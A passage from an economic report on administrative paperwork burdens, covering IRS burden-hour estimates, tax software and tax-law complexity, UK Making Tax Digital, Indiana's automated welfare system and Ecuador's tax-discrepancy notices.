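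If the estimates are right, the technology saved just under 40 million hours in all on the forms where the IRS used it. Over the same three years, the IRS total rose by about 400 million hours, roughly ten times the savings. The agency attributed most of the increase to economic growth and new laws, and more than 225 million hours came from a rise in the number of partnership returns.

None of these comparisons includes a group of similar agencies that did not go digital. Without computers, Congress might have written simpler laws, or it might have written the same laws and hired more clerks, and a national total can't show which.

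The total also mixes the time people spend on paperwork with activity that is largely automated. In 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission halved its estimate of the time brokers take to generate and send a trade confirmation, from one minute to 30 seconds. With some 16.8 billion confirmations a year, this cut the estimated burden by 140 million hours. The largest item in the 2026 tax figures is a form on which brokers report their customers' sales. Brady puts it at 2.18 billion hours, more than all individual income tax returns and about a fifth of all federal paperwork. The IRS expects 4.36 billion of these forms, which works out at half an hour each. Brokers presumably produce most of them by software, so half an hour is probably far too high.

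That form is also third-party data, and it can save the customer work at tax time. Shifting from questioning individuals to collecting data from firms could therefore raise burden hours while reducing the work individuals have to do.

If AI changes how long people spend on forms, the official figures may be slow to reflect it. In the year to spring 2026, the IRS left its time estimates unchanged for 84% of its information collections. Its estimates for tax returns exclude psychological costs, according to the agency definition quoted by the Tax Foundation, a research group. They may also miss unpaid help, such as a daughter sorting her father's receipts, because it is easy to ask filers only about their own time.

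### Tax software and the complexity of tax law

Congress may have written more complicated tax rules because software could do the arithmetic. Zelenak argues in *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* that when people prepared returns with pencil and paper, Congress did not impose very complex calculations on large numbers of taxpayers because it thought that would be unreasonable. As people switched to software, he writes, that constraint weakened and finally disappeared.

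His main examples are the alternative minimum tax and phase-outs. The alternative minimum tax makes people calculate their tax a second time under different rules and pay the higher amount. A phase-out gradually shrinks a tax credit or deduction as income rises, so the taxpayer has to calculate how much is left. A computer can easily do both calculations, which are tedious by hand.

This rebound is unusual because the technology that matters belongs to respondents rather than the institution, and the extra demand comes from legislators. It resembles the case in the small model where respondents get AI.

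There is some anecdotal support for this theory. A commentator at the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, once asked a congressional tax staffer why people would put up with an especially complex new measure. "Turbo Tax," the staffer replied. The commentator suspects there is some truth in the theory but doubts anyone can prove it. He also quotes a related argument by Joe Thorndike that software hides the calculation from voters, so they have less reason to complain about it and bad rules survive longer.

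One rough test is whether tax rules grew faster once software became common. Brady's figures for the length of the instructions to Form 1040, the main individual tax return, go back to 1935.

| Tax year | Pages of instructions | Lines on the form |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 4 | 24 |
| 1955 | 16 | 28 |
| 1975 | 39 | 67 |
| 1985 | 52 | 68 |
| 1995 | 84 | 66 |
| 2005 | 142 | 76 |
| 2015 | 236 | 79 |
| 2025 | 262 | 38 |

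The instructions a little more than tripled in length between 1955 and 1985, then grew four and a half times by 2015. This loosely fits Zelenak's argument. But they had grown thirteenfold between 1945 and 1985, before most people had a computer at home, so growth did not require software. Since 2015, when nearly everyone could use software, they have grown by only 11%. Page counts are also an imperfect measure of his claim, which concerns difficult calculations rather than long explanations. The number of lines on the form is an even worse measure, since it fell from 79 to 23 between 2017 and 2018 while the instructions got a page longer.

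Congress has also made filing simpler in the software era, which counts against the strong version of the argument and suggests that some limit on complexity remained, even if software had loosened it. In the 2013 accounts, OMB reports that a higher exemption from the alternative minimum tax spared at least 20 million taxpayers from filling out the form for that tax. A 2017 law further cut the number of people subject to the tax and nearly doubled the standard deduction, the fixed amount people can subtract from their income without listing individual expenses. According to Brady, this simplified filing for about 30 million people.

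Official estimates of filing time from the decades when tax software spread cannot show whether the software saved people time or whether new rules offset the savings. The IRS calculated these estimates partly from the number of lines on each form, using survey data from 1984. GAO reported in 1998 that the IRS considered this method outdated, in part because of the growth of tax software.

More recent figures come from newer models, which have also changed over time. In Brady's data, the total time spent on individual returns rose by 5%, from 1.86 billion hours in 2017 to 1.95 billion in 2025, with a peak of 2.25 billion in 2023. Out-of-pocket costs rose by 57%, from $31.7 billion to $49.8 billion. The hourly pay that Brady uses to value people's time rose by about 37% over the same period, so spending on help outpaced wages. The average filer now spends about 12 hours and $290 on a return.

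This pattern is what one would expect if people were paying to avoid work they used to do themselves. CFO Dive reports the same pattern in the forecast for business returns in fiscal year 2026, with time falling by 8.3% and total cost rising by 3.2%. But out-of-pocket costs include both software and preparers' fees, so we can't tell from them whether software replaced preparers or rules became so complex that people needed both. Much of the recent fall in hours also reflects updates to the IRS's model. Individual returns account for about 181 million hours of last year's reductions, which Brady attributes to revised modelling and filing assumptions, not to simpler rules.

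If tax complexity and software did grow together, lobbying is another possible link besides Congress's loss of restraint. Three companies prepare nearly 90% of the individual returns that people file electronically, according to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. It argues that the largest, Intuit, has an interest in keeping the tax code complicated, since simple returns don't require software. On this account, the technology created an industry that benefits from the burden and lobbies to preserve it.

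Zelenak's mechanism seems plausible for particular provisions, but the evidence for tax law as a whole is weak. His best examples are rules that millions of people could hardly have followed on paper. The equivalent for AI would be a requirement that a legislature or agency adopts only because it can now expect applicants to have an AI assistant that will handle it. Anyone without an assistant would then have to comply unaided with a rule designed for people who have one.

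### Paperwork created by electronic health records

Adopting electronic health records created paperwork of its own. A 2009 US law offered money to doctors and hospitals that could demonstrate "meaningful use" of certified record software, and they had to report to the government to demonstrate it. The programme's third stage added 4.23 million burden hours in 2017, which OMB lists as the largest increase that year from any new statutory requirement.

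Electronic health records also have to be protected. Federal rules require health organisations to have administrative, physical and technical safeguards, and to keep records of their compliance. In OMB's 2013 accounts, lapsed and reinstated approvals added a net 91 million hours of paperwork, most of them from the information collection for these rules, although the federal total fell slightly that year. The health department had let its approval for the collection lapse and then reinstated it, so the addition was only a change in the accounts, and the organisations had been doing the work all along.

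Both requirements exist because the government wanted proof that providers were using the software and using it safely, so neither is a rebound. This burden can arise even if the new system never leads anyone to ask a patient or doctor for an extra document about a case.

Both figures are small next to the tax totals, but they cover only paperwork the federal government requires. They exclude the time a doctor spends writing a longer note to satisfy a private insurer.

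## Compliance-cost surveys and the position of small firms

A national total of paperwork hours does not show which kinds of firms did the work. Researchers usually survey firms to find out what paperwork costs a particular kind, and small changes in survey design can produce very different answers. Small firms need separate attention because much of the cost of a new requirement is the same regardless of firm size.

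### How researchers measure compliance costs

Compliance-cost surveys ask owners how many hours they and their staff spent on, say, tax last year, and what they paid for help. Eichfelder and Vaillancourt's review, *Tax compliance costs*, separates the firm's own time from fees to outside advisers and other spending. Time is the hardest of these to measure. The owner has to remember it and separate the bookkeeping that tax law requires from the bookkeeping she would have done anyway. Someone then has to choose an hourly rate, and 52 hours a year would be worth £780 at £15 an hour but £2,600 at £50.

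Cost estimates also depend on the time frame in the survey question. One survey might ask about a typical month, for example, and another about the whole year. *Tax Compliance Costs* (Eichfelder and Hechtner 2018) found that estimates under one time frame were on average 39% lower than under the other, and 53% lower for small businesses. The choice of question can therefore make the gap between small and large firms look wider or narrower. The study found no significant evidence that firms that respond differ from those that don't, another common concern about such surveys.

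Estimates from a single organisation also vary. The Federation of Small Businesses (FSB), a UK lobby group, surveyed more than 1,400 owners for a report in April 2025. It estimated that firms spend an average of £4,500 and 44 hours a year on tax compliance, according to London Loves Business' *Tax red tape’s huge cost to small firms revealed in new report*. An earlier FSB report had put the figures at £4,100 and 52 hours, as East Midlands Business Link reports. The newer estimate is about 10% higher for money and about 15% lower for time. Firms may have started paying for work they used to do themselves, but differences in the samples or the questions could also explain the difference.

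A time diary avoids much of the memory problem, since participants write down what they did each day or week. But keeping a diary is paperwork too, so samples tend to be small, and the busiest owners are probably the most likely to drop out. A one-month diary can also miss an annual return, or include it and lead to an overestimate of the yearly total.

Governments often estimate compliance costs with the Standard Cost Model. Like the US estimates of burden hours, it multiplies the time a typical response takes by the number of respondents and by how often each must comply. But officials using the model add up the time for each task, price it at an hourly rate and add the cost of anything the business has to buy. If a million people must file a quarterly report that takes half an hour, and an hour is valued at £20, the annual cost is £10 × 4 × 1 million, or £40 million.

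This method lets officials estimate what a rule will cost before it exists, which surveys and diaries can't do. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the assumed half-hour. If the true average is 45 minutes, the cost is £60 million. The calculation is also based on a typical business that doesn't lose its password or misread the guidance, so it probably underestimates the cost for people who struggle.

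Economists can also infer the cost from what people give up to avoid paperwork. If a taxpayer passes up a $300 saving she could have claimed by finding her receipts, finding them presumably felt like at least $300 worth of trouble. The Tax Foundation describes a quasi-experimental study by the economist Youssef Benzarti, which found that filing costs could be much larger than surveys had suggested. An estimate based on behaviour can include dread and procrastination, which a count of hours leaves out, but it can be too high if some people never knew about the saving.

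York and Muresianu point out in *Reviewing Different Methods of Calculating Tax Compliance Costs* that estimates for the US individual income tax vary widely with the method. A single figure for the cost of compliance therefore deserves little trust unless it comes with an explanation of who was surveyed and what they were asked.

### Why small firms pay more for each pound of turnover

If a requirement costs every firm £1,000 a year, that is 2% of turnover for a firm with a turnover of £50,000 but 0.02% for one with a turnover of £5 million, so the smaller firm pays a hundred times as much relative to its size.

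Compliance costs usually rise somewhat with a firm's size, because a larger firm has more transactions to record. If each firm pays £1,000 plus 0.1% of its turnover, a firm with a turnover of £50,000 pays £1,050 and one with a turnover of £5 million pays £6,000. The larger firm pays almost six times as much, but this is only 0.12% of its turnover, compared with 2.1% for the smaller firm.

The fixed part comes largely from learning what to do. Someone has to read the new rule, decide whether it applies, choose software and set it up, and this takes roughly as long for a firm that sends ten invoices a month as for one that sends ten thousand. A large firm can give the job to a specialist who already knows the subject. In a one-person business the owner does it, often in the evening, or pays an accountant. Measuring the cost against turnover also understates the strain, especially when margins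 are thin. If the firm with £50,000 of turnover makes a profit of £15,000, the £1,000 is nearly 7% of what its owner earns.

If cheaper processing leads an institution to add a new kind of request, small firms will bear a higher cost relative to their size than large firms, even when every firm receives the same form. Governments can offset this by exempting firms below a threshold. The UK's largest current change to small-business tax reporting has such a threshold, but the government is lowering it each year.

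### Making Tax Digital

For decades, sole traders and landlords in the UK have reported their income once a year, in a Self Assessment tax return due by 31 January, almost ten months after the tax year ends. Under Making Tax Digital, a programme run by the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), they must also keep digital records and send HMRC a summary every quarter.

The requirement began on 6 April 2026 for people with more than £50,000 a year from self-employment and property. The threshold falls to £30,000 in April 2027 and £20,000 in April 2028. It applies to turnover, according to HMRC's *Sole traders and landlords earning more than £30,000 urged to act now* (2026), so a plasterer who takes in £55,000 and spends £25,000 on materials and a van is already included.

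For each quarterly update, the software totals the taxpayer's records by category of income and expense. The categories are the same as on the annual return, and the taxpayer makes no accounting or tax adjustments before sending the update. But HMRC's *Use Making Tax Digital for Income Tax* (2024) requires a separate set of updates for each business. A self-employed electrician who used to send one return a year now sends four updates and a return, or eight updates and a return if she also lets out a flat.

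The programme therefore increases the frequency of requests far more than the range of facts requested. It also requires a higher standard of record-keeping, since a box of receipts or a paper ledger is no longer enough.

HMRC's *Act now* (2026) puts the first group at 864,000 people, and HMRC expects about 1,077,000 more in April 2027. The lower threshold in 2028 will add roughly 970,000, according to HMRC's *Reduction of the mandation threshold from £30,000 to £20,000 from April 2028*. Together, these roughly 2.9 million people will send at least 11.6 million updates a year. HMRC could hardly have employed enough clerks to read that many on paper, so the requirement almost certainly depended on digital processing.

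The technology was not enough to cause the extra work on its own, though, and it was not modern AI. The government announced the plan in 2015, and Parliament passed the main legislation in 2017. The stated aim was to reduce mistakes. HMRC's *Making Tax Digital for Income Tax Self Assessment*, its official assessment of the programme's effects, puts unpaid tax from Self Assessment businesses at around £5 billion, or 18.5% of what they owe. The same document describes the programme as a way to "exploit the opportunities offered by digitalisation". So the new digital capacity was at least part of the reason for the requirement, but a law imposed it. An analyst who sorted the extra work by legal cause, as OMB does in the United States, would attribute all of it to the statute.

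### Official costs and claimed savings

HMRC used the Standard Cost Model to estimate the programme's cost to the people it covers. The figures for the two higher income bands come from its assessment. For the lowest band, Bloomberg Tax's *UK Digital Tax Regime to Cost More for Lower-Income Businesses* (2026) reports HMRC's totals of £380 million to make the change and £101 million a year after that. Dividing those totals by 970,000 people gives the approximate averages below.

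| Annual turnover | One-off cost per person | Extra cost per year | One-off cost as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over £50,000 | £285 | £115 | under 0.6% |
| £30,000 to £50,000 | £350 | £110 | 0.7% to 1.2% |
| £20,000 to £30,000 | about £390 | about £105 | 1.3% to 2.0% |

The one-off cost rises as turnover falls, in pounds and not just as a share of turnover. A purely fixed cost would be the same in every row. The cost rises probably because people with smaller businesses are less likely to use digital systems already. HMRC expects little extra cost for those who already use accounting software or report value added tax (VAT) digitally, and more for those starting from paper. The averages therefore combine people who will pay little extra with others who will pay several times the figure shown.

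HMRC puts the total cost for everyone above £30,000 at a one-off £561 million plus a net £196 million a year. These figures use an earlier estimate of 1.75 million people. HMRC's newer headcounts are about 11% higher, which would bring the totals to roughly £620 million and £220 million at the same cost per person.

The £196 million is net of savings, but HMRC counted only £5 million of savings a year, or about £3 a person. That looks odd given HMRC's claim, reported in the insurance broker Simply Business' *How much will Making Tax Digital cost?*, that cloud-based software could save owners 20 to 39 hours a year on record-keeping. At £15 an hour, even 20 hours would be worth £300, nearly three times the annual cost.

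HMRC can honestly hold both figures because the Standard Cost Model, as HMRC applies it, covers only the cost of keeping information for the tax authority or disclosing it to the authority or others. The official estimate therefore excludes time that owners save in running their businesses, but whether the programme leaves the average small business better or worse off depends mostly on that saving.

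The saving of 20 to 39 hours may be overstated, because many people in the programme already use software and have no such saving to make. The rest could have bought software before the law required it, but either did not expect to save much or never got round to it. Eichfelder and Hechtner also found no sign that the e-government applications available in Belgium in 2002 and 2004 significantly reduced compliance costs, but software has improved a great deal since then, so this counts for only a little.

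The FSB's earlier report found that small firms in Making Tax Digital spent an average of £4,562 a year on tax compliance, while firms outside it spent £2,960. Digital reporting probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The programme began with VAT, and businesses registered for VAT tend to be larger and have that tax to deal with as well as income or corporation tax. It would be more useful to compare the same firms' spending before and after they joined.

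The programme looks profitable for the government. HMRC expects it to bring in an extra £975 million in 2030–31, and expected to spend around £0.5 billion of its own on this phase by March 2028. Taxpayers' extra compliance costs come to about £300 million a year across all three income bands. A government might therefore go ahead even if it counted respondents' costs in full (λ = 1 in the small model), provided it also counted each pound of extra revenue as a full pound of benefit. Most of that revenue is presumably tax that people already owed, but they will still feel both the larger bill and the cost of the paperwork.

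These totals don't show whether the quarterly updates are worth having. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, supports digital records but opposes compulsory updates, which it thinks add cost "with little tangible benefits to taxpayers or HMRC". The government's defence, in Parallel Parliament's *Taxation*, relies on its evaluation of the VAT programme, where businesses that kept digital records and updated them more often generated additional revenue. That evidence doesn't separate the effect of digital records from the effect of more frequent updates. If most of the gain comes from software that adds up correctly, HMRC could collect it with a single digital return and spare people the four quarterly updates.

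### Experience since April 2026

The first quarterly updates were due on 7 August 2026. HMRC reported that 436,000 people had sent one and more than 570,000 had signed up (*436,000 sole traders and landlords make their tax digital*, 2026). Of the 864,000 people HMRC had expected, about half had filed and a third had not signed up. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), part of the Chartered Institute of Taxation, called the numbers encouraging but urged HMRC to find out what had stopped the others. It also counted 400,000 people without a tax adviser in the group due to join next April (LITRG, 2026).

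Late filers face no penalty in the first year. From April 2027, each missed quarterly deadline earns a point, and four points lead to a £200 fine. A taxpayer could therefore be fined £200 for late summaries even if she paid all her tax on time.

In September, HMRC began signing up taxpayers who had not done so themselves. This spares them one step, but they still have to choose software and enter their records. The Association of Taxation Technicians also warned them to check that the details HMRC holds are accurate, according to Tax Adviser's *Making Tax Digital 'is not optional'* (2026).

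HMRC describes the updates as short summaries that "take minutes to complete". That may well be true of sending one when the records are in order, but accountants reported difficulties before that stage. ICAEW's *First MTD income tax submission* (2026) reports a survey of 142 members of Accountants Therapy, a peer-support community. The most common obstacle was getting information from clients, named by 67%. One client promised to reply "after my busy period". The survey also found that 46% lacked capacity in their own practice, partly because many wanted to finish the previous year's accounts first. Work that they could once spread over ten months had moved forward into the summer.

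The results were less negative than the complaints. Of those surveyed, 71% filed at least 86% of their clients' updates on time, and 61% found the job as hard as they had expected or easier. Still, the share who thought the programme a bad idea rose from 53% before the first deadline to 64% after it. The rule could bring accountants more paid work, since many clients must make five submissions a year instead of one, but only 25% said that their fees had fully covered their time. For now, accountants are bearing some of the cost themselves.

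MoneyWeek's *More than 200,000 landlords and sole traders* reports that 47% of 215 accountancy professionals surveyed by TaxCalc, which sells tax software, planned to raise prices for clients in the programme. TaxCalc also expected a late rush for accountants to add 5% to 10% to fees before April, though that increase would come more from the deadline than from the rules. HMRC's estimate includes extra accountancy costs, but its average for all costs is about £110 a year, which leaves little room for them. Recognised software can cost up to £420 a year, although free versions exist.

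Neither survey is representative. People who join a peer-support group for accountants may be under more strain than their colleagues, and TaxCalc gains if businesses worry about being late. Larger surveys also point towards higher costs, but the largest measured expectations rather than actual costs. In July 2025 HMRC's Administrative Burdens Advisory Board, a panel of business people and advisers, received 3,146 responses, 77% of them from businesses. About 41% expected quarterly updates to increase their costs significantly, up from 34% a year earlier, and 65% expected no benefits, according to ICAEW's *Most businesses and agents see no benefits to MTD income tax* (2025). The number of responses had fallen by more than two-thirds since 2024, so a change in who answered could explain part of the rise. Ross Martin's *HMRC scores poorly again in annual charter assessment* describes overwhelmingly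 negative comments about the programme in a separate survey of 719 taxpayers and agents on HMRC's service.

The first quarter is also a poor guide to later ones. People only set up the software once, and some of the faults that accountants reported, such as mismatched national insurance numbers, should disappear. But the third update is due on 7 February 2027, a week after the deadline for the annual return. HMRC's evaluation, which includes research from before and after the change, will take until at least 2029. By then the programme will have reached people with a turnover of £20,000.

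Some countries ask for much finer detail than quarterly totals. Since 2019, Italy has required most businesses to send their invoices to each other through a government platform. A small firm has to pay for suitable software and correct any invoice that the platform rejects. A tax authority that holds every invoice can add up much of a firm's income itself, so it could stop requesting some of the summaries it used to require. The cost to the firm depends on whether the authority drops them.

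### Requests from customers and banks

Private institutions send small firms a good deal of paperwork too. A manufacturer may ask its suppliers about their carbon emissions, a software buyer may ask how a contractor stores passwords, and a bank may ask who owns a company and where its money comes from. Some of these requests stem from laws that bind the larger institution, which passes part of the work to its suppliers or customers.

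Private customers often ask a supplier overlapping questions in different formats, whereas a tax authority usually asks each question once. If a small supplier has ten large customers who each send their own security questionnaire every year, and each takes six hours, it spends 60 hours a year on them, more than the 44 hours that the FSB's 2025 report gives for tax. Each customer sees at most six of those hours. A shared standard form would save most of the time, but only if customers accept it in place of their own questions, and they have little reason to if the supplier does the extra work.

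How much a customer considers its suppliers' time probably depends on which side needs the other more. A supplier that relies on a single supermarket for half its sales can't decline to fill in a long form the way a supplier with a rare product can.

AI could plausibly lengthen these questionnaires. A purchasing department that had to read replies from a thousand suppliers had good reason to use tick-boxes. If software can process free text and attachments, the department can ask for policies, certificates and explanations instead. A researcher could test this by comparing how questionnaires changed over time among customers that use such software and customers that don't, all subject to the same laws. The comparison would need to account for the work each question requires as well as the number of questions, since "attach your security policy" is one question but may take a firm without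 a policy several days.

Suppliers can also use AI to draft their answers. Small businesses are already trying it for tax. In the advisory board's 2025 survey, 21.5% of respondents had used AI to answer a query, up from 11.8% in 2024. Even with AI drafting, a supplier that has never measured its emissions still has to measure them.

The law can also limit requests directly, as the European Union has done in sustainability reporting by limiting what large companies may ask of smaller ones. In the small model, such a limit works like a list of items fixed by law. Under a limit on sustainability questions, a customer could still ask more about security, and a small supplier that fears losing the contract may answer voluntary questions too.

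## Natural experiments in welfare automation and tax enforcement

Surveys can show how much time people spend on paperwork, but not how much they would have spent if an office had never bought a particular system. Researchers can estimate this with a natural experiment, in which an outside event exposes some people or places to a change and the researchers compare them with similar ones that went without it. The comparison is more convincing when the rollout is staggered, because places still waiting for the change show what would have happened without it, and a recession that hit every place at once is unlikely to explain an effect that appears in each place when the system arrives.

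### Indiana's automated welfare system

Until 2007, people in Indiana who needed food stamps, cash aid for families with children (TANF) or Medicaid usually went to one of 107 local offices and dealt with an assigned caseworker. Heinrich and Malatesta (2022), in *Postmortem on a Public Sector Contract Collapse*, report that 48% of clients found it difficult to reach a caseworker under this system. According to *State of Indiana*, a November 2008 IBM marketing brochure, one missing document could mean another appointment and visit.

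In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM. People would apply online or by phone, and staff in four service centres would work from scanned documents. Each task went into a computerised queue, so a client who called twice usually spoke to two different operators. The brochure lists the end of one-on-one relationships with caseworkers as a benefit to both clients and the state. The state expected to save $380 million over ten years.

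The system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. The state planned to cover all 92 counties, but call centres were leaving tens of thousands of calls unanswered, and the state halted the expansion in January 2009. It ended the contract that December. By then 59 counties, with 48% of the state's caseload, had switched to the system, and the other 33 had kept their caseworkers.

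In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer compare counties with and without the automated system, using records of nearly 3 million recipients linked to tax data. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time instead of levels. As a hypothetical example, suppose a recession raises food stamp enrolment by 20% in counties without the system and by 2% in counties with it. The automated counties then have 15% fewer recipients than they would have had without the system (1.02 ÷ 1.20 = 0.85), even though their enrolment rose.

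The comparison is valid only if the two groups of counties would have followed parallel trends without automation. The automated counties were poorer and more rural, but their food stamp enrolment had closely tracked enrolment in the other counties for 18 years. Wu and Meyer exclude the two most populous counties, which were never automated and look different from the rest.

| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Effect after one year | Average effect over three years | Effect after six years |
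|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aid (TANF) | 6 months | −24% | −19% | about zero |
| Food stamps | 6 to 12 months | −15% | −10% | −3% (not statistically significant) |
| Medicaid | 12 months | −4% | −3% | −2% |

The Medicaid estimate is the least reliable. It is no longer statistically significant when the researchers allow for other influences that neighbouring counties in the same wave may have shared. The food stamp and cash aid estimates remain significant, but by a smaller margin.

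The rollout also coincided with the Great Recession, storms and floods in 2008, and a new state health programme that drew more applications than expected. Wu and Meyer rule out most of the obvious ways these events could have skewed their results. Unemployment changed similarly in both groups of counties, and the results changed little when they dropped the 26 worst-flooded counties or added counties across the state border to the comparison. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM didn't handle, barely differed between the groups.

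The one exception was the federal income supplement for poor people who are old or disabled. Enrolment in it fell by 2% to 3% in the automated counties, although IBM played no part in running it. Caseworkers may have been telling clients about other programmes, in which case losing the caseworkers raised learning costs beyond the three programmes the state had automated.

These checks don't change the fact that the system faced a surge in demand from its first months. It might have done less damage in a year with lower demand.

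### Lost documents and "failure to cooperate"

Because the new software system was paperless, clients had to resubmit documents that the state already held on paper, and some could not find them in time.

The service centres then failed to keep up with the documents people sent. Wu and Meyer, drawing on Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, report about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost ones by early 2009. Over roughly that period, the share of the state's caseload under the system rose from about 10% to 48%. The number of unprocessed or lost documents therefore grew about 26-fold while coverage grew about fivefold, and the recession probably can't explain the difference.

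A single missing document was enough for a refusal. The Indiana Supreme Court's *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012) describes the two letters an applicant could receive. The first was a form with boxes ticked beside the kinds of proof she needed, such as proof of income or identity. If something was missing at the deadline, she got a second letter with a code and a stock phrase, such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income", which didn't say which document was missing. Someone who had sent everything, only for the centre to lose a page, couldn't tell what to resend.

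The American Civil Liberties Union, whose Indiana lawyers brought that case, has an interest in making the process sound bad. According to the ACLU (2012), the state could ask for as many as 20 to 30 documents, including bank statements and utility bills, and sometimes sent refusals to the wrong address. If the office correctly files each document 99% of the time and errors are independent, an applicant who sends 25 documents has a 22% chance of having at least one misplaced. A long list combined with a strict rule on missing items can therefore lead the state to refuse people who sent everything it asked for.

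Some people who were refused benefits had no realistic way to comply. NPR reports that Omega Young received a letter in the autumn of 2008 telling her to renew her Medicaid. She had ovarian cancer and called to say that she was in hospital and couldn't make the appointment. The state cut off her benefits for failure to cooperate, and she also lost her food stamps and free transport to medical appointments.

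The court ruled that the refusal letters violated due process because they didn't explain the specific reasons for each decision. But it held that the state could refuse food stamps to people who failed to cooperate. Sheila Perdue, who was disabled, was entitled to reasonable accommodations, though not necessarily to a caseworker. The ruling did not limit how many documents the state could ask for.

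Wu and Meyer describe procedural denials but don't count them, so it is unknown how much of the 15% fall in food stamp enrolment came from missing paperwork. Some of it came from people who gave up on the phone or never applied. Still, several of their results fit a paperwork explanation. Cash aid fell further among cases that included an adult, who usually had to prove earnings and compliance with work requirements, than among cases with only children. Enrolment also fell more in counties with low unemployment, where more recipients presumably had wages to document.

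Among people who were receiving all three benefits just before the rollout, the system reduced enrolment in cash aid by 11.5%, in food stamps by 4.2% and in Medicaid by almost nothing over the next three years. Because the same people were dealing with the same call centres, differences in how well they coped with forms can't explain the gap. Cash aid required renewal every six months and a report of every change in income, while Medicaid usually required renewal once a year. Medicaid recipients may also have had help from hospitals, which want patients to be insured, so the frequency of paperwork may not be the whole explanation.

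Eligible people lose benefits at renewal even without automation. In *Program Recertification Costs*, Homonoff and Somerville compare food stamp cases assigned interviews early in the month with those assigned late ones. A late date leaves less time to reschedule a missed interview, and cases with late dates were over 20% less likely to renew. Those that failed to renew because of the late date lost an average of $600 in benefits over the next year. Many re-enrolled quickly, but a quarter stayed off the programme for more than a year. A system that loses documents therefore worsens an existing problem.

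### Who lost benefits

After the rollout, people entering the food stamp programme in the automated counties were needier than new entrants elsewhere. Their earlier incomes were 8.9% lower, and they were 6.7% more likely to be disabled. The added trouble of applying had discouraged people who needed the help less, as Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory of ordeals predicts.

But the people leaving were also needier than those leaving the programme elsewhere. Their incomes were 7.9% lower, and disability was 5.1% more common among them. They had also been on the programme longer and were more likely to be non-white.

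Wu and Meyer think the burden screened out both the least and the most needy. People with little need appear mostly at the application stage, where they can decide the process isn't worth the effort. People with the greatest need stay on benefits for years, so they face repeated renewals, and the burden screens them out there. The remaining recipients were slightly poorer on average, so looking only at that average might have suggested that the system was targeting help well.

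The system may have improved accuracy in one respect. The share of Indiana's food stamp cases with overpayments fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, and reducing fraud was one of the state's aims. But these figures are weak evidence about the system itself because they cover the whole state, including counties that kept their caseworkers.

In Kleven and Kopczuk's model, a burdensome process can be justified if it keeps out enough ineligible people. That justification fits the pattern in Indiana poorly, because much of the harm fell on existing recipients with the greatest need. Even a government concerned only with whether benefits reached the right people would have had reason to object.

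### Technology or the loss of caseworkers

Most of Indiana's welfare staff stayed on when the state automated its system. According to Heinrich and Malatesta, 1,400 public employees, 99.3% of those eligible, took jobs with IBM or its subcontractors, and county offices remained open. (Heinrich had testified as an expert in the lawsuit over the contract.) However, the state eliminated assigned caseworkers, who knew the families and could call about a missing payslip before the deadline.

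Some of the burden came fairly directly from technology. People had to resubmit paper documents for scanning, the platform had technical faults, and the phone queue connected callers to an operator they didn't know. Some also came from how the state and its contractors organised the work. Many operators had too little training, and some fell so far behind that they recommended refusals early to make their performance look timely. The contract's performance standards almost entirely measured process, such as error rates and whether IBM met its milestones. The state had kept final authority over policy and eligibility, so it could have allowed more time for missing documents.

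Counties that got these changes got them all at once, including document scanning and the loss of their caseworkers, so the 15% can't be divided between those two. A state could test document software separately by giving it to half its offices and leaving staffing unchanged.

After ending the contract, Indiana moved eligibility decisions back to local offices and gave people more chances to meet a caseworker. Food stamp enrolment recovered, but the recovery had begun earlier, around the time the state and IBM agreed a plan to fix the system, and it slowed after the contract ended. Better management of the same technology seems to have helped, and the return of caseworkers can't explain the whole improvement.

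### What frequent checks cost the office

Indiana's renewal schedule existed before IBM arrived. The results suggest that requiring people to renew more often causes more of them to lose their benefits, but not that automation leads an office to require more frequent renewals. Knowing what stops an office from checking eligibility constantly would help answer that second question.

Unrath studied a quarterly report that California used to require from food stamp recipients, and concluded that abolishing it improved welfare. He allows that frequent checks may mostly deter people with higher earnings and less need, whereas the people who left the programme in Indiana had lower earnings and greater need. But he found that the checks cost more to carry out than they saved through better targeting.

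Cheap processing weakens that argument. If software made each quarterly check almost free, better targeting might save more than the office spends, and a budget office could reasonably propose bringing the report back. The main burden of the policy would then be the time recipients spend on the report.

The losses also compound when checks are more frequent. Suppose each check removes 5% of eligible recipients for procedural reasons and nobody re-enrols within the year. One annual check leaves 95% of them on the programme, while four quarterly checks leave about 81%. In practice many people re-enrol, but they have to complete more paperwork to do so.

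### Ecuador's letters about missing revenue

Tax authorities already hold a lot of third-party data, so in principle they could ask taxpayers for less information. Ecuador's experience is closer to the rebound, though the burden it placed on firms was light.

To deduct the cost of their purchases, Ecuadorian firms must report each month how much they bought from each supplier. The tax authority adds up what a firm's customers report to get a minimum figure for the firm's sales, which it supplements with records from card companies, banks and customs. It began collecting the purchase reports digitally in 2007 but compared them with tax returns only in special cases, such as audits of large companies. In 2011 it began comparing them on a large scale.

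*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines almost 8,000 notices that the tax authority e-mailed in 2011 and 2012 to firms whose reported revenue was lower than the figure from other sources. The authority asked these firms to file amended returns. Across all incorporated firms, 24% of returns reported less revenue than third parties did.

Between 11% and 19% of notified firms filed an amended return, depending on the round. Some of the e-mailed notices never arrived, including about 7% that bounced, but many firms must have received one and done nothing. By law, the authority could prosecute a firm for failing to amend only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which it couldn't afford to do.

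The response also depended on whether the notice gave the amount of the discrepancy. The first round of notices left it out, and firms that raised their reported revenue added only 36 cents for each missing dollar. When later rounds included the amount, such firms added 93 cents per dollar, and more than a third of those that amended matched the authority's number exactly.

But firms also raised their reported costs, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. Tax is due on profit, so this left almost no extra profit to tax. The sample notice in the paper shows declared revenue of $190,500 and a third-party figure of $255,300, a gap of $64,800. A firm with the average response would report about $60,000 more revenue, $58,000 more costs and $2,400 more profit. Under Ecuador's rules at the time, it would owe roughly $500 in extra tax. If it had corrected its revenue and left its reported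 costs unchanged, it would have owed nearly $14,000.

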